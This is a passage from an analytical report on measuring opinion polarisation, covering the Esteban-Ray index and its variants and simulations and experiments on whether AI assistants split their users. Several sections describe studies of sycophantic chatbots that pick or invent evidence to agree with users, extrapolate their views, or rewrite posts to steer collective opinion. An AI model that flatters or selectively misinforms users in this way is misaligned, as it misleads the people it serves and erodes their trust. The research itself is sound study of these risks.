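If a third of users had moved by the time of the December survey, one researcher would report that the assistant had reduced polarisation, another that it had increased it, and another that it had had no effect, even though all three applied the Esteban-Ray formula to the same answers. Because the choice of groups can decide the result, researchers who make that choice after collecting the data have a great deal of freedom to find what they expect.

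Bins also distort distances. With five bins, a user at 3.9 and one at 4.1 count as two steps apart, while users at 2.1 and 3.9 count as identical. Alvim and colleagues point out that their index is zero whenever all opinions fall into one bin, however they are arranged inside it. Esteban and Ray's earlier work with Carlos Gradín offered a statistical method for sorting a population into groups, but Duclos and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher still had to choose the number of groups.

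*A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) avoids boundaries by comparing cumulative distributions, meaning the share of people at or below each position. It does so because any interval defined as "the centre" has arbitrary edges. By its standard, every stage of the example is more polarised around 5 than the stage before. However, this comparison does not clearly order many pairs of distributions, and ranking those pairs still requires a numerical measure.

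Expert ratings offer some guidance on which grouping is closest to what people mean by polarisation. In *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*, Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021) built an index from about sixty polarisation researchers' ratings of 15 invented distributions on a five-point scale. *A Polarized Discourse* sets out the resulting formula, which adds up disagreements between pairs of people on opposite sides. It leaves out pairs on the same side and pairs that include someone neutral. In the example, this index rises at every stage.

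That favours sorting users by side, but not decisively. The formula has no term for the size of groups, so it could not have produced a dip even if the experts had seen one. Aranda and colleagues compared several measures with the experts' ranking of the same 15 distributions, and the Esteban-Ray index with an alpha of 0.8 tied for the closest match. It put roughly 19 in 20 pairs of distributions in the experts' order, compared with about three in four at an alpha of 1.6, the value Alvim and colleagues use. The comparison is better evidence against high alphas than for or against the dip.

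### When neighbouring groups merge

The index has another weakness on fine-grained scales. Suppose half the users are at 7, a quarter at 2.9 and a quarter at 3.1. The index is 0.76. As the two quarters approach each other, it falls towards 0.75, but when they meet at 3 it jumps to 1.00. An imperceptible change of opinion raises the index by a third because the two small groups now count as one group twice the size of either.

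Duclos and colleagues call this an "unpleasant discontinuity". It makes the index depend on how precisely a survey records opinions. If a slider records tenths of a step, and each camp is spread evenly over ten neighbouring marks, the index for camps around 3 and 7 is about 0.1 instead of 1.00. Rounding the same answers to whole numbers would bring the index most or all of the way back to 1.00.

Esteban and Ray suggested a remedy in their 1994 paper. Each person has a "window of identification", regards everyone inside it as similar, perhaps with less weight for those further away, and feels alienated only from people outside it. Unlike a bin, the window is centred on the individual, so users at 3.9 and 4.1 are in each other's windows unless the windows are very narrow.

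A window that reaches two steps in each direction removes the dip. Users at 1 and 3 then identify with each other, everyone's identification stays at 0.5, and the index rises from 1.00 to 1.33 when a third have moved. The index still rises, to 1.19, if people two steps away count half as much as people at the same position and distances enter the formula as before.

With a window of one step, however, the dip returns in full. The researcher now has to choose a width instead of bins, and Duclos and colleagues remark that the foundations for any particular width "appear unclear". For opinions, a survey might provide a basis for the choice by asking respondents how far someone's rating has to be from their own before they stop thinking of that person as being on their side.

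The second remedy, which Duclos and colleagues developed in 2004, replaces separate groups with a smooth curve. The Duclos-Esteban-Ray index is:

P = K × ∫∫ f(x)^(1+α) × f(y) × |y − x| dy dx

Here x and y are any two positions, and f(x) is the density at x, the height of the curve there, which indicates how closely people are clustered around that position. Integrals replace the Σ sums in the original formula. Identification now depends on density, so it grows gradually as two clusters drift together and begin to overlap.

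The lower limit of 0.25 on alpha follows from the axiom that tightening a cluster on each side of the centre must not reduce polarisation. Tightening also brings the members of each cluster closer together, so identification needs enough weight to offset the lost distance. The upper limit of 1 follows from the requirement that squeezing a single cluster towards its own average must not increase polarisation. If alpha were above 1, the gain in identification would outweigh the loss of distance.

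When alpha is at its upper limit of 1, the two effects cancel, and not only for single clusters. Suppose an assistant doubles every user's distance from the average opinion, so that camps around 4 and 6 become camps around 3 and 7 that are also twice as wide. The continuous index rises by 41 per cent if alpha is 0.5, but does not change if alpha is 1. Duclos and colleagues do not think a satisfactory measure needs to have this last property, so they prefer to report a range of alphas. The extra axiom that singles out 1 is therefore a serious drawback here, because the continuous index then does not register one of the simplest ways in which users could become more extreme.

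The continuous index also falls before it rises. If each camp in the example is spread evenly over one step of the scale, the index at an alpha of 1 falls from 1.08 to 0.84 when a third of users have moved, and ends at 2.08.

Using a density also doesn't entirely free the researcher from choosing groups. The density has to be estimated from a finite set of answers. Duclos and colleagues do this by turning each answer into a small hump and adding the humps together, so the width of the humps determines who counts as a neighbour. Their rule makes the humps narrower as the sample grows, which works for income because it can take almost any value. When answers are whole numbers, a large sample produces a row of separate spikes, and at an alpha of 1 quadrupling the number of respondents would roughly double the index even if the distribution of opinions stayed the same.

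### Squaring the distance

Crespo and Raventós-Pujol propose changing how the index treats distance. They begin with rankings they consider plainly wrong. In one example, people leave a central group in equal numbers for positions very close to the two end groups. The reasoning behind Axiom 3 suggests that polarisation should rise when the centre empties, but the Esteban-Ray index falls for any alpha of 0.3 or more.

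Suppose a third of users are at each of 1, 5 and 9 on the driving charge, which gives an index of 1.19. If half of the middle third then moves to 1.1 and the other half to 8.9, the index falls to 1.11, even though users now form two tight camps with no one between them. If the middle third had moved to 1 and 9 instead, the index would be 2.00.

When distances are squared, the index for this example rises from 7.11 to 8.77. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol show that squaring also corrects the result in their example for every alpha up to the limit of about 1.6. In a second example, a population gathers into two clusters with more distance between them. The original index wrongly ranks the clustered population as less polarised when alpha is above 0.5, while the squared version does so only when alpha is above 1.45.

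Squaring the distances shrinks the dip in the example of camps moving from 3 and 7 to 1 and 9, but does not remove it. The squared index starts at 4.00, falls to 3.77, returns to 4.00 when a third of users have moved, and ends at 16.00. Its largest fall is 6 per cent, compared with 19 per cent without squaring. The loss of identification is still abrupt, but the larger increase from distance outweighs it. The jump at a merger is unchanged in proportion, and the squared index still rises by a third when the quarters near 3 meet.

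The original index scores an even split between 3 and 8 on the ten-point scale well above a 90/10 split between the two ends. The squared index reverses the order, scoring the even split 6.25 and the 90/10 split 7.29. Someone who thinks of polarisation as a contest between large camps will consider the squared index worse than the original.

There is also little sign that people judge distance this way. In the formula based on Koudenburg and colleagues' experts, opposed pairs two, three and four steps apart on the five-point scale have weights of 1.07, 1.35 and 1.98. The last weight is about 1.85 times the first. It would be twice the first if weights were proportional to distance, and four times the first if they were proportional to squared distance. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol themselves mention research on other kinds of social distance in which alienation levels off once people are far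 enough apart. A user at 2 may well consider users at 8 and 10 equally wrong.

For opinion data, an identification window looks like the better repair. In the example with the emptied centre, a window only a tenth of a step wide raises the index to 1.98, because users at 1 and 1.1 then belong to the same camp. Squared distance satisfies the axioms as Crespo and Raventós-Pujol restate them, and it doesn't require the researcher to choose a width. But it corrects the ranking by changing the value of distance, when the original index went wrong by putting users with nearly the same opinion in separate camps.

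## What the index assumes about population size

Every index value so far uses population shares, so a thousand users and a million users get the same score if the same fraction of them holds each opinion. The axioms do not imply this. It is a separate assumption about how polarisation depends on the number of people, and it matters for a user base, which can double in a year and whose members also belong to larger populations.

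### Multiplying the population

The population-size condition in Esteban and Ray's theorem, also called Condition H, concerns any two distributions of which the first is at least as polarised as the second. Multiply every group in both by the same positive number, and the first must still be at least as polarised. In symbols, with n for the list of group sizes and y for the list of positions:

If P(n, y) ≥ P(n′, y′), then P(λn, y) ≥ P(λn′, y′) for every λ > 0.

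This assumption rules out some plausible ways that people might identify with a group. For example, a sense of belonging might stop growing once a group has 1,000 members, perhaps because nobody can picture a larger crowd. One population of 2,000 users has 500 at each of 0, 3, 7 and 10 on the scale from 0 to 10, and another of the same size has 1,000 at 3 and 1,000 at 8. When all the groups in a population are the same size, its polarisation per pair of people is the average distance between people multiplied by their identification with their group.

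| | Four groups | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 users | 4.25 × 500 = 2,125 | 2.5 × 1,000 = 2,500 |
| 4,000 users | 4.25 × 1,000 = 4,250 | 2.5 × 1,000 = 2,500 |

The two camps are more polarised at first, but doubling both populations reverses the ranking. Condition H forbids this, so doubling a group must always multiply identification by 2^α, whether the group grows from 5 people to 10 or from 50 million to 100 million. An alpha of 1 implies that someone who already shares a view with 50 million others would feel twice as much belonging at 100 million, and it is hard to see why they would.

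The condition doesn't specify how to compare a population with a larger copy of itself. If the formula uses numbers of people instead of shares, multiplying every group by λ multiplies the index by λ^(2+α). One factor of λ comes from the people who feel antagonism, another from the people they feel it towards, and λ^α from identification. Doubling a user base without changing its mix of opinions therefore multiplies the index by eight at an alpha of 1, and by about twelve at 1.6.

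Dividing the raw index by the total population raised to the power 2+α turns every count into a share, so the index no longer grows when the population is scaled up. Both versions satisfy Condition H, so choosing the divided version requires the further judgement that a larger copy of a population is exactly as polarised as the original.

### A society of its own or part of a larger one

Esteban and Ray qualify this judgement. Shares suit comparisons between separate societies, such as two countries of different sizes, but the internal divisions of a small group within a larger society should count for less. The formula reflects this if the shares are fractions of the whole society. If a group makes up a fraction m of the population and has no position in common with anyone else, disagreements among its members add m^(2+α) times the group's own index to the total. At an alpha of 1, disagreements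 within a group that makes up a tenth of the population add a thousandth of that group's own index.

The index can be calculated for users alone or for the whole country, and one result can rise while the other falls. Suppose half of a country is at 3 on the driving charge and half at 7, and a fifth of each camp uses the assistant. Over the year, all the users move two steps outwards, to 1 and 9, and everyone else stays put. The index for users alone doubles from 1.00 to 2.00. The index for the whole country falls from 1.00 to 0.85, because the users have left two large camps to form two small ones.

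Shares of the user base are the natural choice for measuring whether an assistant splits its users. But the index was meant to help predict conflict, and users don't vote or campaign as a separate society. A user at 3 can find allies among all the citizens at 3, most of whom may never have opened the assistant. A rise in the user-base index is therefore evidence about the assistant's users, and a claim about the country needs a separate calculation that includes non-users.

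### Whole people and fractions of people

If people are indivisible, as Crespo and Raventós-Pujol insist, Condition H can cover only whole-number multiples. With suitable units, it then requires, for example, that identification with a group of six equal identification with a group of two multiplied by identification with a group of three. This requirement alone would leave the values for prime-sized groups unrestricted. But identification must also never fall as a group grows, and Paul Erdős showed in 1946 that only power functions have both properties. Group size therefore still enters the index as size raised to alpha.

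The index's treatment of distance is less secure. Axiom 1 requires the merger of two small groups to raise polarisation if they are close enough together. With squared distance, the merger lowers polarisation because the large group feels less alienation, and raises it because the merged group identifies more strongly. The decrease is proportional to the size of the small groups, and the increase to that size raised to the power 1+α, so the increase shrinks faster as the groups get smaller.

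If groups can be arbitrarily small, then for any gap between two groups, some pair is small enough that the loss outweighs the gain, so squared distance fails the axiom. If every group must have at least one person, only finitely many sizes are smaller than the large group. For each size, some gap is narrow enough for the gain to outweigh the loss, and the narrowest of these gaps works for all of them, so squared distance satisfies the axiom.

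The argument is valid for any finite population, but the gap it relies on shrinks as the population grows. Take a large group at 0, two single users on either side of 8, an alpha of 1 and squared distance. The merger raises the index only if each user is within a certain distance of the midpoint:

| People in the large group | Greatest distance from the midpoint, in steps |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 |
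| 500 | 0.36 |
| 500,000 | 0.011 |
| 100 million | 0.0008 |

Treating people as divisible is a good approximation for a user base of hundreds of millions. At that size, the two users would have to agree to within a thousandth of a step, which no survey could detect. The fact that people come in whole numbers does make a real difference in a simulation with a few dozen agents, or in a small survey treated as a population in its own right.

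A better defence of squared distance for large populations is that tiny groups should not decide the matter. If the axiom covers only groups at least a fiftieth the size of the large one, each small group can be up to 1.1 steps from the midpoint, however many people there are. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol point to a similar tension in the work of Duclos and colleagues, who say they are not studying isolated individuals but rely on vanishingly small groups in their proof. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol conjecture that the continuous index would also have more rivals without the assumption that such groups count.

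### A formula that makes every agent a group

Group size can also go wrong in a more basic way. Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks*, simulate a social media platform with 50 artificial users, or agents, whose opinions lie between −1 and 1. They print the Esteban-Ray index as:

P = K × Σᵢ Σⱼ |oᵢ − oⱼ| / n^(2+α)

Here oᵢ and oⱼ are the opinions of agents i and j, n is the number of agents, K is 1 and alpha is 1.6. The sums run over agents instead of positions, and every agent counts as a group with a share of 1/n. That is correct if no two agents hold exactly the same opinion. If half the agents are at −1 and half at +1, each belongs to a group of n/2 agents, but the printed formula still counts each agent as a group of one.

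For this even split, the double sum is n², so the formula gives n^(−1.6). The grouped index, which combines all agents at the same position, gives 0.5^1.6 for any number of agents.

| Half at −1, half at +1 | Printed formula | Grouped index |
|---|---|---|
| 50 agents | 0.0019 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 agents | 0.000016 | 0.33 |

The formula makes a larger population with the same split appear far less polarised. It equals the average distance between two agents divided by n^α, where n is the number of agents. Even when n is fixed, the formula doesn't capture identification, because the divisor is constant and distributions are ranked by spread alone, whatever the value of α. If 50 agents spaced evenly from −1 to 1 gather at −0.5 and 0.5, the formula's value falls from 0.0013 to 0.0010, while the grouped index rises from 0.0013 to 0.16.

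It is unclear whether this affected the results, because the printed formula cannot have produced them. Donkers and Ziegler report index values of up to about 1.5, but their formula allows at most 0.0019 for 50 agents. The grouped index cannot exceed 0.33, and even the plain average distance cannot exceed 1. Their appendix on the experiments names the index again but gives no other definition.

The reported values look more like those of a measure of spread than those of a grouped index. Some runs ended with two camps at the extremes and an index of about 1.5, and others with a third group in the centre and an index of about 1.3, or 87 per cent as much. Three equal groups at −1, 0 and 1 have 89 per cent of the average distance of an even split between −1 and 1, but only 46 per cent of its grouped index. However, a grouped index could also give the 87 per cent ratio if very few agents were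 in the centre.

It would be safer to group the agents before calculating the index. *An Extension of a Measure of Polarization* (Esteban, Gradín and Ray, 2007) adapts the index to populations divided into intervals, which suits opinions that can take any value. Survey answers from real users also need grouping, because an index that treats each answer separately shrinks as the sample grows if no two answers are the same.

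### What the simulation found

In Donkers and Ziegler's model, agents see a feed of eight messages at each of 100 time steps. A message close enough to an agent's own opinion attracts the agent, and a more distant one repels it. The threshold between the two is the agent's tolerance, which ranges from 0 to 2. A language model can write and interpret the messages, but most of the opinion experiments instead used templates and gave agents direct access to each author's opinion. Results are averages over five runs.

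With a tolerance of 1.4 or more, agents converged on the centre however far apart they started. With a tolerance near 1 and initial opinions spread over almost the whole scale, they formed two extreme camps with no agents in between. When agents could see messages only from their own side, the index stayed moderate, at about 0.4 to 0.5, for all but the highest tolerance. Donkers and Ziegler take this as evidence against the idea that isolation among like-minded people drives extreme polarisation. But the model assumes that distant opinions repel, so it already allows contact with opponents to push agents apart.

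Donkers and Ziegler also added up to ten extremists on each side of a mostly neutral population. The index peaked when the two sides were partly mixed. With full mixing, most of the other agents stayed near the centre even with all twenty extremists present. They warn that a high index could mislead in that case, because it may mainly reflect the extremists' fixed positions.

The uncertainty about the index does not undermine the broadest of these results. Plots of the opinion distributions show directly whether the agents reached consensus or split into two camps. Every run had 50 agents, so population size did not distort comparisons within the study. But finer rankings, such as which degree of mixing polarises most, depend on a measure that readers cannot reconstruct from the paper.

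A second part of the study put 122 people on a simulated platform for ten minutes, with 30 pre-programmed agents discussing universal basic income. Participants who saw polarised discussion rated it as much more emotional and less uncertain than those who saw moderate discussion, and they wrote fewer comments, an average of 0.28 against 0.77. The discussion's level of polarisation also affected how much their opinions changed, but their ratings of its tone did not explain the effect. The experiment had no unexposed group, and participants read a public feed instead of talking to an assistant, so it provides little evidence about whether a chatbot would divide them.

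### Users who join and leave

The simulation has a fixed number of agents, but a real user base gains and loses members all the time. Using population shares removes the effect of changes in the number of users, but not the effect of changes in who they are.

Suppose a million users rate the driving charge, with 300,000 at 3, 400,000 at 5 and 300,000 at 7. At an alpha of 1, the index is 0.55. Half of the users at 5 then cancel their accounts, and nobody changes their mind. The index for the remaining 800,000 is 0.66, a rise of 19 per cent. But the raw index, computed from numbers of people, falls by 39 per cent because the user base has shrunk.

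Tracking the same people over time avoids this illusion. Among the 800,000 who stayed, the index was already 0.66 in January. The reason the others left still matters. If they left because they disliked being flattered, the assistant made its user base more polarised by driving moderates away, but it did not make anyone's opinion more extreme.

New users can also hide a real change. If 100,000 of the original million users move from 5 to 3 and another 100,000 move from 5 to 7, the index for that million rises from 0.55 to 0.70. If 400,000 new users then join at 5, the index for the whole user base is 0.54, slightly lower than in January. A company that surveyed only its current users would conclude that little had changed, although a fifth of its original users had moved from the centre to one of the two camps.

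## What the index and opinion models assume about like-minded contact

Users who move from the centre to 3 and 7 raise the index even if none of them have met. The formula counts how many people share a position, not whether they talk to each other. Identification, which Esteban and Ray build into the index, concerns what members of a camp feel once it exists. Homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, is part of theories about who influenced whom as the camps formed.

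The group identification that the index assumes and the mutual influence that opinion models assume can each occur without the other. Car commuters may all oppose a driving charge because each of them would have to pay it, without ever discussing it. They may feel solidarity only when a newspaper reports how many they are. A dozen friends may influence only each other for years and still form a cluster too small to affect the index.

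### Camps whose members never meet

According to *Measuring Social Polarization with Ordinal and Categorical Data*, traditional measures of income polarisation assume that people clustered around an income level form a cohesive group, which might express its unrest through social action. People on similar wages may well share a union or a neighbourhood, but people who use an assistant mostly talk to it alone, and the conversation doesn't show them how many other users hold the same view.

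In the earlier example of two equal camps at 3 and 7, the index is 1.00 at an alpha of 1. If the people at 3 don't know that others at 3 exist, they may feel no identification, and then the model implies no antagonism either. The value of 1.00 still describes the clustering correctly, but it is poor evidence of tension.

One reply is that users already belong to parties, families and online networks, and can identify with those. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, similarly criticise earlier models of sycophantic chatbots for including only the user and the chatbot. In their model, a person's belief responds to feedback from the chatbot, a pull towards the beliefs of social neighbours, and random noise. Simulated networks stayed stuck in a false belief unless a few well-connected members learned the truth and passed it on, so outside contacts do not automatically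 correct a chatbot's influence. The derivation also assumes conformity strong enough to keep everyone near the average, which leaves little room for two lasting camps.

The reply is right about most people, but accepting it changes what a researcher has to measure. If the sense of belonging comes from a party, the group sizes again have to include people who never use the assistant. Parties and friendships also tend to bring similar people together, so a split among users could have formed through those ties rather than in the chat.

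### Whether a split needs homophily

Pedraza, Saintier and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical insights from a model of opinion formation*, built a model that produces two camps only with homophily. Each person holds a fixed number of arguments for or against something, and their opinion is the balance between the two. In each round, everyone meets a random partner. If the partner influences them, they drop one of their own arguments at random and copy one of the partner's, also at random. On the scale from 0 to 10, the chance of being influenced is:

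(1 − gap/10)^k

Here gap is the distance between the two opinions and k is the strength of homophily. Every meeting has an effect when k is 0, but when k is 3, a meeting between users with opinions of 3 and 7 has an effect about 22 per cent of the time.

Without homophily, opinions settle into a distribution with a single peak. Pedraza and colleagues call this "quasi-consensus", because some disagreement remains around the peak. In simulations with 1,000 people and five arguments each, most people ended up near the middle when k was 1 and at the extremes when k was 3.

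When people hold two arguments each, the index can be computed by hand. If arguments for and against are equally common, the population without homophily ends with a quarter of people at 0, half at 5 and a quarter at 10, for an index of 1.25. With any homophily, no one remains at 5 and the index reaches 2.50, the maximum on this scale. When people hold three arguments each, the homophily parameter k has to exceed about 0.71 before the extremes outnumber the middle. Homophily is therefore necessary for camps to form in this model, but not always sufficient.

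The camps come from random drift. Someone who talks only to people with the same balance of arguments is as likely to gain an argument in favour as one against. But once that person and all their partners have only arguments in favour, they have no others to pass on. Chance eventually leaves people and their partners with arguments for only one side, and only contact with people who hold opposing arguments can change that.

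Homophily also contributes to polarisation in other models. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes models of biased assimilation, in which people interpret information in favour of what they already believe. This bias can polarise a population, particularly if the network is homophilous enough. In another model in the review, people move towards their contacts' opinions while also forming and breaking links. The population polarises if opinions converge slowly and the network separates into two nearly isolated parts.

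Donkers and Ziegler got two camps in their 50-agent simulation by assuming that distant opinions repel each other. Wang, Liu and Wu (2025), in *The stability of bi-polarization on dynamical directed graphs*, instead assume that people with opposite opinions ignore each other. Their model has three opinions, which on the driving charge would be for, neutral and against. A randomly chosen person copies the opinion of someone they follow, unless the two are on opposite sides. Links between people break and form much faster than opinions change.

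Wang and colleagues call homophily weak if links between people who agree last longer than links between a neutral person and someone on either side. It is strong if links between opponents are also the shortest of all. Given weak homophily, two camps are stable if and only if

T₁ < (T₀ + T₂)/2

where T₀ is the average duration of a link between people who agree, T₁ of a link between a neutral person and someone on either side, and T₂ of a link between opponents. The reason is that neutral people provide the only way out of a camp. Links to opponents are harmless to the camp because nobody copies an opponent.

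Two of their examples show that strong homophily is neither necessary nor sufficient:

| Agree (T₀) | One side and neutral (T₁) | Opponents (T₂) | Strong homophily? | Camps stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | No | Yes |
| 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.1 | Yes | No |

The model still assumes the weak form of homophily, so it does not show that camps need none. Its rule that opponents never copy each other also has part of the effect that homophily has in other models. Even when two camps are stable, a consensus of neutral people is stable too, and the starting point determines which outcome occurs. The model does not include an assistant, but it suggests that a chatbot that takes the user's side could matter by replacing time with neutral acquaintances.

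### Simulated people who are language models

The models so far describe people with formulas. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, used language models as the simulated people and found that whether homophily matters can depend on the language model. Their 100 agents debated whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after every part has been replaced. In the balanced version, half started at "strongly agree" and half at "strongly disagree" on a seven-point scale. In each of 100 rounds, every agent heard an argument from a random neighbour. Its opinion moved one step towards the neighbour's if it accepted the argument, moved one step away if it rejected it, and stayed the same if it ignored it. Cau and colleagues repeated this on five networks, ranging from no homophily to complete homophily.

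In mixed networks, agents running on Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, left the extremes within about 20 rounds, and most came to agree or mildly agree. More homophily made this shift slower and less regular. With Gemma 3, a small model from Google, about half the agents stayed at each extreme, whatever the network.

Cau and colleagues then told agents how opinion was divided among their neighbours. Once they had this information, the Gemma agents began to move towards agreement in mixed networks, though complete homophily still preserved the even split. An assistant's users usually don't know how many others hold a view.

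The agents began in two opposed camps, so the simulation tests whether camps dissolve, not whether they form. Under complete homophily, some Llama agents left the extremes. This result is hard to interpret because under the published procedure two agents with the same opinion never change it, so agents at the same extreme should have stayed there. The broader finding is a warning to anyone who uses language models to predict how an assistant's users will behave, because a researcher would have concluded from Gemma agents that homophily is irrelevant and from Llama agents that it matters a great deal.

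### One AI between everyone

Other researchers have kept the formulas for people and added an AI that all of them use. Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, starts from a "bounded confidence" model, in which people listen only to those whose opinions are close to their own. The AI, or oracle, reports the average opinion of the whole community. When nobody has independent access to the truth, each person's next opinion is:

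β × oracle's answer + (1 − β) × average of all opinions within ε of their own

β is the weight they give the oracle and ε is the largest difference they tolerate. Rodrigo simulated 500 people with opinions spread between 0 and 1. Without the oracle, a small ε leaves several separate clusters. When everyone always consulted the oracle, all opinions converged, even if β was only 0.01. When people listened to the oracle only if its answer was within ε of their own opinion, clusters could persist.

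Rodrigo's oracle unites people because it gives everyone the same answer, even across boundaries that stop people from influencing each other. It stops uniting them if they dismiss answers they dislike. Unlike a sycophantic assistant's answers, the oracle's don't depend on who is asking.

In Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, the AI rewrites what people say to each other, as when a platform offers to polish a post. Each person's next opinion is:

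λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of their contacts' edited opinions

λ measures how stubborn the person is. In the simplest version, the AI changes an opinion x to mx + (1 − m)ν. The point ν is the one opinion that the AI leaves alone, and it pulls every other opinion towards it, more strongly the smaller m is.

Tsirtsis and colleagues show that repetition through the network can amplify a small bias. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is suitably balanced, the final shift in the average opinion equals the bias of a single round of editing multiplied by:

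(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

To estimate realistic edits, researchers asked a language model to improve human-written posts, then simulated the edits' effect on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. In the simulation, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

The simple version of the model shifts the average opinion but brings camps closer together, even under complete homophily. Suppose λ is 0.3, m is 0.9 and each of two equal camps hears only from its own members. The average opinion then moves by 1.9 times the one-off bias, while the distance between the camps shrinks to 81 per cent of what it would have been without the AI.

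The simple version could not have given any other result, because a straight-line edit that keeps every opinion on the scale can't increase the distance between two opinions. An AI's edits would have to follow a curved line to make supporters' posts more favourable and opponents' posts more hostile. The edits in the Twitter simulation were curved, but Tsirtsis and colleagues tracked the average opinion and did not test whether users split into camps.

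### How far a reply has to go

A simple example with invented numbers illustrates when an assistant could separate its users through one-to-one conversation alone. Users hold opinions on either side of a common point, here 5 on the scale from 0 to 10. The assistant's reply is on the same side of that point as the user's opinion and s times as far from it. The user then moves a fraction w of the way towards the reply.

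If a user is a distance D from the common point, the reply is at sD, which is (s − 1)D further out. The user moves w(s − 1)D, so the new distance is:

D × [1 + w(s − 1)]

The distance between two camps changes by the same factor in every round. The table starts with half the users at 3 and half at 7 and sets w at 0.1.

| Where the reply lies | s | Factor per round | Distance between camps after ten rounds | Index after ten rounds |
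|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the common point | 0 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| Halfway to the user | 0.5 | 0.95 | 2.39 | 0.60 |
| At the user's own position | 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Half as far out again | 1.5 | 1.05 | 6.52 | 1.63 |

The first row resembles Rodrigo's oracle, which gives everyone the same answer. In the third row the assistant agrees perfectly with every user, and opinions don't change because each reply matches the position the user already holds. The camps separate only in the last row, without any contact between users. Replies like those in the last row do occur. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots often rephrased and extrapolated what users had said.

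The rule moves existing camps apart but does not gather scattered users into camps. If users start evenly spread from 0 to 10, replies with an s of 1.5 stretch the whole distribution. After ten rounds, about 19 per cent of users are at or beyond each end of the scale, and a survey would record them at 0 or 10. The other 61 per cent are still evenly spread. Any clusters at the ends form because the scale stops there, so it matters whether the users in them really agree with each other.

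### When agreement counts as evidence

The illustration treats a reply as a position that the user moves towards. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) treat it as evidence about whether a claim is true. Under that assumption, a chatbot's agreement alone can move users' beliefs further apart. Whether to support the driving charge is not a question of fact, so an equivalent claim would be that the charge reduces traffic.

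Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two possible answers, with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with a probability of 3/5.
3. With probability π, the chatbot picks or invents whatever evidence best supports the answer the user has just voiced. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
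4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5. Suppose a user is 70 per cent sure that the charge reduces traffic and the chatbot is fully sycophantic (π = 1). The user says that it does seven times in ten, and the reply then raises their confidence to about 78 per cent. They express doubt the other three times, and the reply lowers their confidence to about 61 per cent. The average is just under 73 per cent, so the user tends to move further in the direction they already leaned. A user who starts at 50 per cent becomes over 99 per cent confident after twelve more replies for one side than for the other.

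Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy (π). The users were identical at the start, each 50 per cent sure, and had no contact with one another. With an impartial chatbot, very few became 99 per cent sure of the false answer. The proportion was significantly higher even when π was 0.1, and at full sycophancy it reached half, while the other half became confident of the truth. If beliefs are placed on a scale from 0 to 10 and rounded to whole steps, this split raises the Esteban-Ray index from zero to about 2.50, its maximum.

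At lower levels of sycophancy, genuine evidence favours the truth and the camps are unequal. For example, if 20 per cent of users ended up sure of the false answer and 80 per cent sure of the true one, the index would be 1.60. Chandra and colleagues report how many users reach the false belief but do not compute a polarisation index.

To check that sycophancy was responsible, they also simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random. It also misled some users, but fewer, because its inventions did not depend on what the user had just said. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true evidence reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, since the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention.

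Warning users also helped only partly. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how sycophantic it was as they went along, were much less likely to reach the false belief. They were most vulnerable to moderate sycophancy, because constant flattery was easy to detect. A chatbot that selected true evidence misled these users more often than one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

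In the argument-swapping model of Pedraza and colleagues, agreement could separate people in another way. If an assistant replaced the human partner and drew its arguments from the user's own mix, its replies would match the user's views on average. But the user would forget an argument in every round and get back only kinds they already held, so they would gain and lose arguments at random until one kind disappeared. A user who started with three arguments in favour and two against would end up with only arguments in favour 60 per cent of the time and only arguments against the other 40 per cent.

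One assistant can therefore move its users' opinions apart without homophily if its replies take each user's position further than the user does. Replies that merely repeat a user's position have this effect only if users mistake the agreement for independent evidence or let it replace arguments for the other side.

Agreement can also keep people's views apart when they would otherwise have converged. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) give each simulated user a personal assistant that keeps a running average of the user's past values. In each round, the user's values move partly towards that average and partly towards the values of their social contacts. The user's values also vary at random and adapt to the wider environment. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an assistant that adapts too little can lock people into outdated values.

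A simplified version of the model shows what this could do to two equal camps. It omits random variation and the environment, and gives everyone as many contacts in one camp as in the other. Without assistants, social influence would bring the camps together completely. If each assistant kept pulling its user towards their first-day opinion as strongly as their contacts pulled them towards the centre, half of the original distance would remain indefinitely. If the assistants kept updating their averages, the camps would still merge, but more slowly. In both cases a survey would show opinions converging, even though the assistants had limited or slowed the convergence.

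## Experiments that measured opinions before and after a chatbot conversation

The simulated assistants pushed people apart or held them together because researchers wrote rules that made them do so. Experiments can test whether real conversations have similar effects. Usually, people state their opinions, talk to a chatbot and state their opinions again, while a comparison group chats about a neutral topic or doesn't chat at all. Researchers typically report averages, spread or gaps between parties instead of the Esteban-Ray index, so readers have to work out what the results imply about opinion camps.

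### Six ordinary chatbots and 65 proposals

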